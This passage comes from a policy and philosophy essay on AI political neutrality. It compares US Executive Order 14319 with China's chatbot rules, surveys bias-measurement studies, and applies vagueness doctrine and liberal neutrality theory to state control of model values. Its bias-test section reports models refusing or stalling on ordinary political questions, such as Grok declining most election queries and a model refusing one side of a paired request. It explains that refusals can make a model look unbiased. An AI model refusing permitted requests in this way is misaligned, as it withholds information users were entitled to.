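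Some critics of Executive Order 14319 compare it with the Chinese rules, and they have a point. Both governments object to certain ideas in models and describe them loosely. The order's "ideological dogmas" is no clearer than the Chinese rules' "harming the national image". Both also set standards of accuracy that an official could use to enforce an opinion as fact. The Chinese standard calls for answers that conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", while the order calls for "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The order's wording is better, because the mainstream can be wrong. The Missouri attorney general's letter about chatbots that ranked Trump last is perhaps the closest American parallel, since it concerned an unflattering answer about the country's leader.

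The differences are larger:

| | China's Interim Measures and standard | US order and purchasing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of services to the mainland public | Vendors of models to federal agencies |
| When | Before release and afterwards | Under a contract |
| Disclosing a slant | No defence | Can satisfy the order |
| Penalty | Correction orders, fines or suspension of the service | Loss of the contract, plus limited costs |
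| Constitutional review by courts | None | Available |

The two sets of rules apply to nearly opposite groups of models. The Chinese Measures exempt models that an organisation uses internally, while the US order covers the government's own use, not the public market. Among the versions of the hypothetical rule on systemic racism, the Chinese Measures resemble version C, which binds every provider, and the order resembles version A. A developer that sells in both countries could meet both sets of rules with separate models, though a US agency may ask about changes the developer made for the Chinese regulator.

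The FTC's proposed policy is closer to the Chinese rules in scope because it covers products for the public. But it would let a company keep any slant that it prominently disclosed. Under the Chinese rules, a provider could not offer the public a chatbot that favoured independence for Taiwan, even if it disclosed the slant.

American penalties can be harsh too, as the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic showed. But Anthropic could criticise the government in public, sue it in two courts and win in one. If Congress enacted version C, the American rule would resemble the Chinese one in scope and perhaps in penalties. The main remaining difference would be that a developer could ask a judge to strike down the American rule.

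## Can a language model be neutral, and can anyone measure it?

China's standard for chatbots sets pass marks, so a developer can check its model against them before filing. Executive Order 14319 requires models to be "neutral" and "nonpartisan", but neither the order nor Vought's memorandum sets a passing score. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, wrote in *AI's Political Architecture* that the Trump administration had not yet explained how to define or measure ideological bias. If developers cannot tell what neutrality requires, or nobody can check whether a model is neutral, officials have wide discretion over which companies to punish.

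### Four neutral answers to one question

Suppose a user asks an agency's chatbot whether laws that make voters show photo identification are racist. The chatbot could try to be neutral in four ways:

- It could refuse, explaining that it does not discuss political questions.
- It could treat both sides equally. It would explain, with similar care and at similar length, that minority citizens are less likely to have the right documents, and that the laws apply to everyone and are meant to prevent fraud.
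- It could match public opinion. Polls have regularly found that most Americans support these laws, so it would probably answer no.
- It could follow expert consensus. It would report that researchers have found racial gaps in who holds identification, but that several large studies have found little effect on minority turnout.

Each answer has a defect. A refusal gives the user no information. Equal treatment requires somebody to decide what the two sides are, and it may leave out people who think the laws are partisan rather than racist. Public opinion varies between countries and over time, and whether people support a law is not quite the same question as whether it is racist. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes an early tool that nevertheless used public opinion as its standard. Experts can estimate the effect on turnout, but they cannot settle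 whether a law that unintentionally burdens one group more is racist, because that depends on what "racist" means.

The executive order seems to apply more than one standard of neutrality. Its truth-seeking principle suggests following expert consensus, and its neutrality principle suggests treating both sides equally. These often lead to the same answer, but a chatbot that gave equal space to both sides on whether human activity causes climate change would misrepresent the science. The order contains no rule for which principle prevails when they conflict.

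### Why full neutrality may be impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel et al., 2025) argues that no answer to a political question is free of politics. A moderate answer still takes a position, saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. Nobody can fully verify neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Neutrality is also technically hard to achieve because people with opinions write and rate the training data, and because a model's output is partly random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

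These arguments rule out perfect neutrality, but they leave more room than the title suggests. A football referee is also committed to certain values, such as fair play, and can still treat both teams alike. Fisher and colleagues accept this in substance. They borrow Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

| Technique | What happens | Main cost |
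|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users learn nothing, and one-sided refusals are a bias |
| Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Users may be confused or read a fact as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still do harm |
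| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and parallel topics alike | Answers are less personal |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Models with different leanings compete | Users may not know which model leans which way |

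A developer cannot use all of these at once, because uniform neutrality requires giving a Democrat and a Republican the same answer and reflective neutrality requires giving them different ones. The order would accept some kinds of transparency, since it lets developers encode a judgment if users can readily find out about it.

Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques the models of the time used. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints on 99.3% of political-opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, which the researchers thought it should answer directly. They acknowledge that their choice of the right technique for each kind of question is subjective, and someone who thinks human rights are open to debate would grade Claude's answers differently.

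### Why questionnaires give unstable results

Early tests often gave models a political questionnaire written for people. The best known is the Political Compass, which places people on an economic and a social scale based on how strongly they agree with a series of statements. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, ran this test on eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, answer format, order of options and other details. Most models leaned towards the libertarian left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format all strongly affected where a model landed.

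Part of the reason is probably that a questionnaire rules out the answer a model would normally give, such as a summary of the arguments. If a model has only a weak tendency either way, a small change in wording can change its choice.

An October 2026 test of voting advice had the same problem. The research group Convovo told two models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, to name one candidate in each US race and not to hedge. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97% of the time. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？* ("Does AI have party leanings too?"), explains that both percentages leave out refusals and votes for other candidates. Convovo asked each model about 479 races three times each, and out of 1,437 answers per model, GPT-6.1 Sol refused 313 times and Grok 4.7 refused 375 times.

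Convovo then turned off web search and tested two versions of the question, one giving only the name of the race, as before, and one listing the candidates' names and parties. When the names were listed, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. A regulator could therefore describe Grok 4.7 as strongly Republican or as almost always refusing to answer, depending on the set-up. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question.

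### Tests that use open questions

Developers have moved to tests that resemble ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair approaching a topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. In November 2025 the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. These scores do not carry over to later models.

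Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to grade its competitors' models, which invites suspicion, so it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. But Claude and GPT-5 could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the grades are accurate. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

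OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) evaluates single answers instead of pairs. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. Among the older models, o3's worst score was 0.138 and GPT-4o's was 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions led to more bias in the answers than charged conservative ones.

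The reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero for bias. Answers that the developer considers ideal would therefore violate a contract that required no bias at all. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations are not about politics, so the estimate is of little use for judging how common bias is in those that are.

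### How the choice of pairs changes the score

A paired test depends on somebody's view of which requests are opposites. Suppose a grader rates each answer from 0 for a refusal to 4 for excellent help. If the two answers in a pair get ratings *a* and *b*, the pair scores 1 − |*a* − *b*| / 4, and the model's result is the average over all pairs. An invented chatbot gets these ratings:

| Left-leaning request | Right-leaning request | Ratings | Pair score |
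|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for higher taxes on the rich | Argue for lower taxes on the rich | 3 and 3 | 100% |
| Argue for stricter gun laws | Argue for looser gun laws | 4 and 3 | 75% |
| Argue that voter-ID laws are racist | Argue that voter-ID laws are not racist | 4 and 4 | 100% |
| Argue that voter-ID laws are racist | Argue that opposing voter-ID laws is racist | 4 and 1 | 25% |

A tester who uses the first three pairs gets (100 + 75 + 100) / 3, or about 92%. A tester who replaces the third pair with the fourth gets (100 + 75 + 25) / 3, or about 67%, from the same chatbot. The testers disagree about the opposite of calling a law racist, and neither is obviously wrong. One thinks it is denying that the law is racist, while the other thinks it is calling the law's opponents racist for assuming that minority citizens cannot manage to get identification.

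Under this formula, a chatbot that refused every request would score 100%. Refusals also distort results when they affect only one side. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compared how models analyse legally equivalent conflicts between different countries. In 22.3% of pairs, one Qwen3.5 model rejected the premise for only one of the countries. Leaving out pairs with refusals or rejected premises made the model look substantially less biased.

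Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, found a similar effect in real models. Their test, developed at the Center for AI Safety, consists of requests for praise and criticism of 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. The helpfulness consistency score measures how fully the model does what the user asks, and the sentiment consistency score measures whether the two answers use the same tone, framing and standards of proof. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but refused a "blanket attack" on Islam. People disagree about whether the two religions are fair counterparts in a country where Muslims are a small minority.

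### What readers see

Another approach is to ask the public. Hall, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven companies, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion. Respondents saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of xAI, which advertises its models as unbiased. When the researchers told models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less biased and better.

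Hall accepts that readers may consider a false answer neutral and a true one slanted. A developer that trained its model only to seem neutral would therefore have a reason to make it present settled facts as uncertain.

For the *Washington Post*, Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put the same lab's questions to newer models in June 2026 and classified the answers himself. He limited them to 30 words, and Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more space for context. OpenAI could not reproduce the results. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments. The table sets these figures beside Phan and colleagues' scores for the same models, including their own run of Anthropic's public pairs:

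| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pairs | 90% | 91% | 53% |
| Helpfulness consistency | 76.3% | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Sentiment consistency | 38.0% | 40.5% | 25.2% |
| Only left-leaning arguments (*Post*) | 80% | 7% | 40% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same results in the first three rows and very different results in the last. The paired tests measure what a model does when a user asks for one side, while the *Post* measured how it answers an open question. A model can help both parties fairly and still give a left-wing answer when nobody has asked for a side. Executive Order 14319 makes an exception for judgments that the user prompts, so the *Post*'s kind of test is closer to what the order forbids. But Vought's memorandum gives prompt pairs as its example of a bias test.

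Gemini's balance also had an odd result. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, it was the only model to offer an argument in favour. Some readers will think neutrality requires this, while others will see it as a reason not to want neutrality on every subject.

The political centre also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most were near the middle of Swedish politics, though Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. A model that is centrist in Sweden could easily seem left-wing in Texas, where far fewer politicians support publicly funded health care for everyone.

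Most of these tests use a developer's programming interface or a fresh conversation, but many people use an account that remembers them. In the days just before the November 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. The effect is small and the analysis preliminary, but an official who tested a model without memory would miss it. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote.

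### Whether a slanted model changes minds

Bias in a chatbot matters more if it changes what people think. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher and other researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions after talking with either an ordinary version of ChatGPT or one with a liberal or conservative bias. The University of Washington reports that members of both parties who used a biased chatbot were more likely to lean in its direction than those who used the ordinary one. Phan and colleagues cite another experiment, with 935 voters, in which short conversations with models reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. Neither result shows how long such changes last or whether they affect votes.

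Warning people that a model is biased can reduce its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model argued against misconceptions that participants held. On a scale from 0 to 4, their agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points after a strong warning that the model was biased, so the model kept most of its influence. Because the model was correcting errors, the warning also left participants believing the misconceptions more than they would have without it. Rules that make developers announce a bias could have the same side effect if the announcement makes users distrust accurate answers.

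### When a neutrality rule is too vague

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids laws so unclear that ordinary people must guess their meaning or officials can enforce them as they please. Courts call such laws void for vagueness. Courts are stricter when a law affects speech, because people who cannot tell what is forbidden will avoid saying things that are allowed. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the Federal Communications Commission's decisions against television networks over brief swearing and nudity, because the commission had not given fair notice that they would break its rules.

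*Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) is closer to the problem with AI. Minnesota banned "political" badges and clothing at polling places. The Supreme Court accepted that a state may keep polling places calm, but struck down the ban because the state had not defined "political" in a way that election workers could apply consistently. The Court relied on free-speech law rather than the vagueness doctrine, though its reasoning was similar.

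A law requiring every chatbot to be "politically neutral" would be vulnerable for the same reason. The developer of GPT-5.5 could not know whether an official would use Anthropic's pairs, on which the model scored 90%, or the *Post*'s method, under which 80% of its answers were one-sided. Version C of the hypothetical rule on systemic racism is much clearer because it names the forbidden opinion, but that also makes the viewpoint discrimination obvious. Replacing the named opinion with a general word like "neutral" makes the law vaguer.

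Lawmakers could avoid the vagueness by putting a test in the law, such as a score of at least 90% on a published set of pairs of opposing prompts. Developers could probably pass. Phan and colleagues raised a small Qwen model's score on Anthropic's pairs from 82% to 98% by training it on roughly 1,000 other prompts. But the government would then have to decide whether the opposite of "voter-ID laws are racist" is a denial or a counter-accusation, and penalise developers who had trained their models on the other interpretation, which would raise the free-speech objection again.

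Vagueness is a weaker argument against a contract. In *Finley*, the arts-funding case, the Supreme Court tolerated loose standards when the government was paying for something and not punishing anyone. A vendor can also ask what a term means before it bids. If the agency terminates the contract for default, the vendor can challenge the termination before a board of contract appeals or in the Court of Federal Claims, where the government has to prove the default. Judges there are more likely to interpret an unclear clause than to strike it down, and they sometimes read it against the government because the government wrote it.

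The doctrine still applies to some degree when the government is not acting as a regulator. In *Keyishian v. Board of Regents* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down New York rules against "seditious" teachers in public education because teachers could not tell which statements might get them fired. A vendor could cite the case against version B, which covers its public chatbot. The case would be less useful against version A, where the agency is only describing its own product.

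Disclosure duties avoid part of the problem, because a vendor knows whether it has handed over its system prompt and an agency can check. Vought's memorandum relies mainly on these duties. Duties to disclose test results are less clear, since a vendor could truthfully report a score of 90% on one test and omit a score of 38% on another. An agency would learn more if it named one test for all bidders and asked for the model version, settings, questions and grader. Vought also suggests that agencies ask vendors for tools that compare different models' outputs. An agency could use them to put its own questions to each model, with the system prompt and memory settings that its staff or the public will have.

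## What would liberal neutrality ask of a state that shapes AI?

If an agency published an exact test of political balance that every vendor could pass, vendors could no longer complain that the rule was vague. But someone could still object that a government should not decide how AI models answer moral questions. Liberal neutrality is the most developed theory behind that objection. "Liberal" here refers to a tradition in political philosophy that prioritizes freedom and equality, not to the American left.

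### The principle in its main texts

Richard Arneson, who rejects neutrality, explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) that its supporters see it as a generalization of religious tolerance. They think a state that takes no side between Catholics and Protestants should also take no side between a life of prayer and a life of surfing.

In "Liberalism" (1978), an early statement of the principle, Ronald Dworkin argued that a government treats its citizens as equals only if its decisions are, as far as possible, independent of any particular idea of the good life. He gave the example of a scholar who values contemplation and a man who likes to drink beer in front of the television. A government that favours the scholar because it considers his life nobler does not treat the other man as an equal.

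Bruce Ackerman, in *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), turned the principle into a rule for arguments about power: anyone who holds power must be able to justify it to those who question it, without claiming that his own idea of the good is better than theirs. Charles Larmore, in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), advised people who disagree to fall back on beliefs they share. Larmore later based this advice on respect. He argued that because people can think and act for reasons, respecting someone means making political principles "as justifiable to that person as they are to us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*).

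John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) begins with reasonable pluralism, the fact that free people who reason well still disagree about religion, philosophy and morals. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which draws on his political idea of the person, describes the "duty of civility" that follows from this fact. When citizens use political power over one another, they should appeal to a shared idea of justice rather than their "comprehensive doctrines" (their whole outlook on life).

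Rawls limited neutrality to "constitutional essentials", such as voting and free speech. His requirement would therefore apply less to a parks agency's choice of software than to a law on what every chatbot may say.

### Four kinds of neutrality

Suppose a labour ministry wants more tax revenue and therefore wants more parents to take paid jobs. It instructs its careers chatbot to encourage any parent who is thinking of staying at home with small children to go back to work. Whether the ministry is neutral depends on the kind of neutrality:

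| Neutrality of | The state violates it if | The careers chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Its basic reason is that one way of life is better or worse than another | Passes, because the reason is revenue |
| Aim | It tries to make one way of life more or less successful | Fails, because the ministry wants fewer parents to stay at home, if only as a means |
| Treatment | Its policy helps or hinders some ways of life more than others | Fails, because the chatbot encourages only one choice |
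| Effect | One way of life gains more than its rivals and the state does not make up the difference | Fails if the advice works |

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten proposed neutrality of treatment because he thought the existing theories misjudged obvious cases. Suppose legislators establish an official church only to make the majority respect the government more, without caring whether the church's teaching is true. Their reason is neutral, but hardly anyone would call an official church neutral.

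Neutrality of effect would rule out an official church, but it would also rule out almost everything else a state does. Freedom of religion, for example, disadvantages a dull sect that could once stop its members from leaving, and liberals do not think they owe that sect compensation. Rawls considered neutrality of effect impracticable, and most other defenders of neutrality reject it too.

Neutrality of effect would be an especially bad standard for AI. An accurate answer about the age of the earth weakens some religious beliefs and leaves others alone. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* quotes Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who points out that a machine built to have no influence on beliefs "would lie" to stop users from changing their minds.

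Neutrality of treatment depends on what the state provides, not on the results. In Patten's example, a town lets any group book a field for the sport of its choice. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers may never find enough players for a game, but the town has given both groups the same right. Similarly, the labour ministry could treat parents equally by having its chatbot explain how each choice affects a family's income and pension, even though more parents might still choose one option than the other.

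He describes three ways for a state to treat people equally, and each has a counterpart for AI. A state can choose not to intervene and let people choose among private models. It can provide something nearly everyone needs whatever their outlook, such as protection against chatbots that give wrong medicine doses. Or it can support each outlook separately, for example by making sure a public library's chatbot is as useful to someone planning a Catholic baptism as to someone planning a humanist naming ceremony.

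Patten treats neutrality as a strong reason that others can outweigh, and as strongest in matters such as religion, sexuality, art and family. Neutrality in this sense does not protect views that would deny other people the same freedom, so a white supremacist cannot demand equal help from the library's chatbot in the name of fairness.

### An argument against value requirements

These theories support a general argument against official values in AI:

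1. The state may not use its power to favour a disputed idea of the good life.
2. A government that sets the values of widely used models uses its power to do this.
3. No justification is available that avoids disputed ideas of the good.
4. Therefore, governments may not set the values of widely used models.

The argument is valid, but each premise can be challenged. Its conclusion is also far too broad, since it applies even to rules that few people would oppose, such as one forbidding a public chatbot to encourage murder.

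### May the state promote a good life?

Perfectionists deny that the state must stay out of disputes about the good. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz highly valued personal autonomy but thought that it requires worthwhile options, and that adding a worthless one does not improve anyone's life. A state that values autonomy may therefore support good options and discourage bad ones. Raz also feared that strict neutrality would endanger "many cherished aspects of our culture".

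George Sher, in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997), added that every government influences its citizens' preferences in ways that bypass their reasoning, whether it means to or not. He concluded that influencing them this way on purpose need not reduce their autonomy further. Steven Wall, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, thinks neutralists value agreement too highly compared with other goods.

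Suppose a city's youth service runs a chatbot that steers a bored teenager away from online betting and towards a music class. Perfectionists can easily explain why this is acceptable, since they think the state may favour music as a better pursuit than betting. A neutralist needs another reason, such as the risk of gambling debts, and many people would think the perfectionist explanation better.

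The best reply is that such a policy is unfair to the people it fails to persuade. Patten points out that no government programme converts everybody. Those who keep the disfavoured way of life still pay for the programme, and their way of life may become more expensive or harder to pursue as others leave it. He accepts that the benefit can outweigh this unfairness, for example if a small subsidy saves opera from disappearing. The benefit of the youth service could outweigh it too.

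Perfectionism also limits the state, because it lets the state promote only ways of life that really are better. The government therefore has to be right about which ones are. Wall has proposed a limited rule of neutrality for perfectionists, under which a state that supports the good must be even-handed between ideals when there is no rational basis for ranking them. If one administration forbids models to express a view on race and the next requires it, at least one of them is promoting a mistake. The free-speech group FIRE objects to making engineers reshape their models for "every new political climate", and a perfectionist has as much reason to object as a neutralist.

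### Is buying a model a use of state power?

Neutralists often apply their principle to persuasion and spending as well as to force, so it may cover purchasing rules even if, as a defender of those rules can say, a contract forces nobody to do anything. The philosopher Gerald Gaus argued that political power is always coercive, and taxes that people must pay fund an agency's chatbot. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, which defends some state promotion of the good against Gaus, accepts that such promotion relies on "an indirect form of coercion" but considers this justifiable.

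Patten's objection applies even without coercion. If a town uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse stadium and builds nothing for residents who do not care for lacrosse, it treats them unfairly, even though nobody has to play. An agency that bought a chatbot to spread one idea of the good life would be unfair in the same way.

The nearest precedent in the neutralists' writings is Dworkin's essay "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985). Dworkin compared a culture to a language, which gives people the possibilities from which they choose, and argued that the present generation should protect the culture's richness for later ones. He refused to argue that opera is a finer pleasure than football. He also preferred general support, such as tax relief on donations, to grants that officials award to particular institutions.

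His solution is open to doubt, because preferring a rich culture to a simple one seems to be itself an idea of the good. Other neutralists took the opposite view. Ackerman, for example, opposed public subsidies for opera, as Cohen explains in his reply, *Operas and Citizens*.

If Dworkin's solution works, it supports Singapore's funding of models for Southeast Asian languages, which adds to what people can choose from, as funding a library or a concert hall does. It gives no support to a clause about how a model must discuss racism, because that clause selects the content.

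But an agency also has reason to control its own chatbot because it needs the chatbot to do a job. A tax office that uses its chatbot to explain the tax code is not acting as a patron of culture or promoting a way of life. Premise 2 is therefore false of most clauses in most government contracts. It becomes plausible when a clause is unrelated to the agency's work or affects people who are not using the agency's services.

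### Is it more neutral to leave values to the companies?

If governments do nothing, developers set their models' values. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the usual AI alignment goals of making models helpful, honest and harmless contain many of liberalism's moral assumptions. Developers who follow these goals prioritize preventing harm and exclusion, and give no explicit place to loyalty, authority or the sacred. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports research in which Western models generally portrayed figures associated with liberal values more positively, while Chinese models favoured figures associated with state stability.

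A neutralist can answer that neutrality binds states because they tax and punish people and claim to act for all of them. A company that sells a Catholic chatbot does none of this. Competition among many such companies may produce very unequal results, but as with the softball players and the cricketers, the state has not treated anyone worse than others.

This answer is less convincing when only a few companies make the most capable models. Dworkin wrote in 2011 that our moral surroundings should be "created organically by the decisions of millions of people". Decisions by a handful of post-training teams do not fit that description. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that alignment itself can produce a consensus, which could narrow the range of moral views in a society.

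The concern justifies some government action, but it does not necessarily justify having officials write the answers. They could enforce competition law, require developers to disclose their specifications, or make it easier for users to switch. Fisher and colleagues call the result neutrality through diversity. Some of that diversity already exists. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* mentions Gab AI and Truth Search, two chatbots from conservative social media companies.

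The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, worries that people will seek out chatbots that reinforce what they already believe. It wants each system to be accurate and to stay neutral on "lawful normative views". That is a reasonable goal for a developer. A regulator would have a harder task if it tried to enforce that goal by identifying which outlooks companies neglect and giving those outlooks extra help. De Vries (2020) argues that states cannot avoid giving some ideas of the good life an advantage, but that attempts to even out these advantages fail to respect citizens as equals.

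Companies also have a legitimacy problem. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three ways of choosing a model's values: asking large numbers of people, training on human ratings, and writing a constitution. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, they concluded that none of these makes a model's morally controversial answers politically legitimate. For neutralists, being elected would not by itself solve this problem for a government, just as a majority vote would not justify an official church.

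### Can a justification avoid disputed ideas?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applied Rawls's approach to AI before chatbots were widely used. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth. Even if one did, he argues, its supporters could not persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone. Building that theory into AI would therefore impose it on people who reject it, and with a powerful technology this could become a form of domination. He concludes that the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles.

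He considers three ways of doing this. One is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights, which some base on the sacredness of life and others on a contract between citizen and state. Another is to use Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Behind the veil, they would probably agree that AI should be safe, and perhaps that humans should be able to control it. The third is to combine people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure.

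Premise 3 is therefore false for some requirements. A Catholic, a Marxist and a libertarian can all accept a rule that a public chatbot must not help poison the water supply. But people stop agreeing as rules become more specific. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that agree on words like "justice and fairness" but differ over what they mean. The Swiss charter behind Apertus has the same weakness.

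He also denies that governing a territory gives anyone the right to decide how people there use AI. A dissident who thinks China deserves criticism, for example, has no reason to accept its ban on harming the nation's image, however many of his neighbours support it.

More recent writers look for a justification that the people affected could accept. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), see alignment as a matter of treating people's claims fairly. They argue that it is not enough to make a model follow its user's intentions, or to make it helpful, honest and harmless. In another essay, Gabriel writes that AI systems in major social institutions must meet a standard of public justification. On that view, a chatbot that helps decide who gets welfare benefits needs a better justification than one that suggests recipes.

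An official could also avoid judging a model's answers by asking people who disagree with one another to rate them. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed a definition for this purpose. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tests the idea that a neutral answer wins similar approval from opposing sides, using 200 prompts from Reddit users and 208,152 ratings from 7,434 participants. By default, every model except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives on average, though the lean varied by issue.

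People can apply this standard without deciding which side is right, so it is a good candidate for a neutral justification. Like other tests of readers' reactions, though, it can reward a false answer.

### May the state defend equality?

Corey Brettschneider, a political theorist at Brown University, thinks that liberal states should not try to be neutral about their own foundations. A state protects the Ku Klux Klan's freedom to speak because it regards all citizens as free and equal, which the Klan denies. If the state only protects the Klan's speech, people may think it has no view about racism. In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2010) and a later book of the same title, Brettschneider argues that the state should protect such speech and also publicly criticise it.

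He sets two limits. The state may try to persuade people, but it must not prohibit opinions or punish people for them. And it should criticise only views that conflict with equal citizenship, not every view it considers immoral. In his example, which is useful for AI, someone who supports affirmative action and someone who wants employers and universities to ignore race both have a plausible idea of equal citizenship, so the state should condemn neither.

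Under this theory, an agency's chatbot may say that racial segregation was wrong without also presenting the segregationists' case. It must not tell a user that either supporters or opponents of affirmative action are racists.

Brettschneider counts spending as a way for the state to express itself, because people can refuse the money, except where nobody else could pay for the speech. But he criticises *Rust*, in which the Supreme Court let the government stop federally funded clinics from discussing abortion. He thinks the government was free to express a view, but not to keep citizens from learning about their own legal rights. A housing agency would make the same mistake if its rule on systemic racism stopped a chatbot from telling a rejected tenant that the law sometimes forbids unintentional discrimination.

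Fox (2016) objects that Brettschneider underrates the danger of persuasion that bypasses people's reason. The objection is more serious for a chatbot than for a public holiday or a monument, because a chatbot can adapt its tone to a lonely user and return to the subject the next day, while a monument to Martin Luther King is the same for everyone. A state that follows Brettschneider's advice should at least make its chatbot give reasons and tell users whose view it is presenting.

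### Does neutrality cover disputed facts?

So far the argument has been about ideas of the good life, but "systemic racism exists" is not one. A monk and a stockbroker can agree about it, and two monks can disagree. It combines several claims, which a chatbot might have to separate when a rejected mortgage applicant asks about it:

- Lenders turn down black applicants more often than white ones. This is a matter of statistics.
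- Ordinary lending rules and the effects of past discrimination cause much of the difference. Researchers can investigate this, and they disagree about how much.
- The result is racist even if nobody intended it. This depends on what racism and justice are.

Neutrality between ideas of the good does not directly apply to any of these. The last claim is about justice, and no liberal thinks a state can avoid taking positions on justice. But enacting a majority's view of justice does not make it an established fact, and people who lost the vote can fairly object if the government's chatbot presents it as one.

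For factual claims, Rawls's idea of public reason is more helpful. He let citizens rely on common sense and on the conclusions of science when these are not controversial. But it is hard to decide who has to agree before a claim counts as uncontroversial. If any public dispute made a fact controversial, a chatbot could not say that vaccines work. Okolo, a Brookings researcher, told Michigan Public (2025) that some people regard "basic facts with scientific basis" as left-leaning. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information can differ between political viewpoints, so treating them equally may require a model to use worse information.

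A question should count as open if competent researchers still disagree about it after looking at the evidence. A state that follows this test will sometimes give answers that please one party more than the other, but most neutralists accept unequal effects of this kind. However, the government should not be able to declare a question open or settled because of which party benefits from the answer.

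### The hypothetical rule and its mirror image

We can now judge the rule on systemic racism morally as well as legally. The table compares the original rule, which bans models from presenting systemic racism as established fact, with two alternatives. The first also bans them from presenting its absence as established fact. The second is the reversed rule, which requires them to affirm that systemic racism exists.

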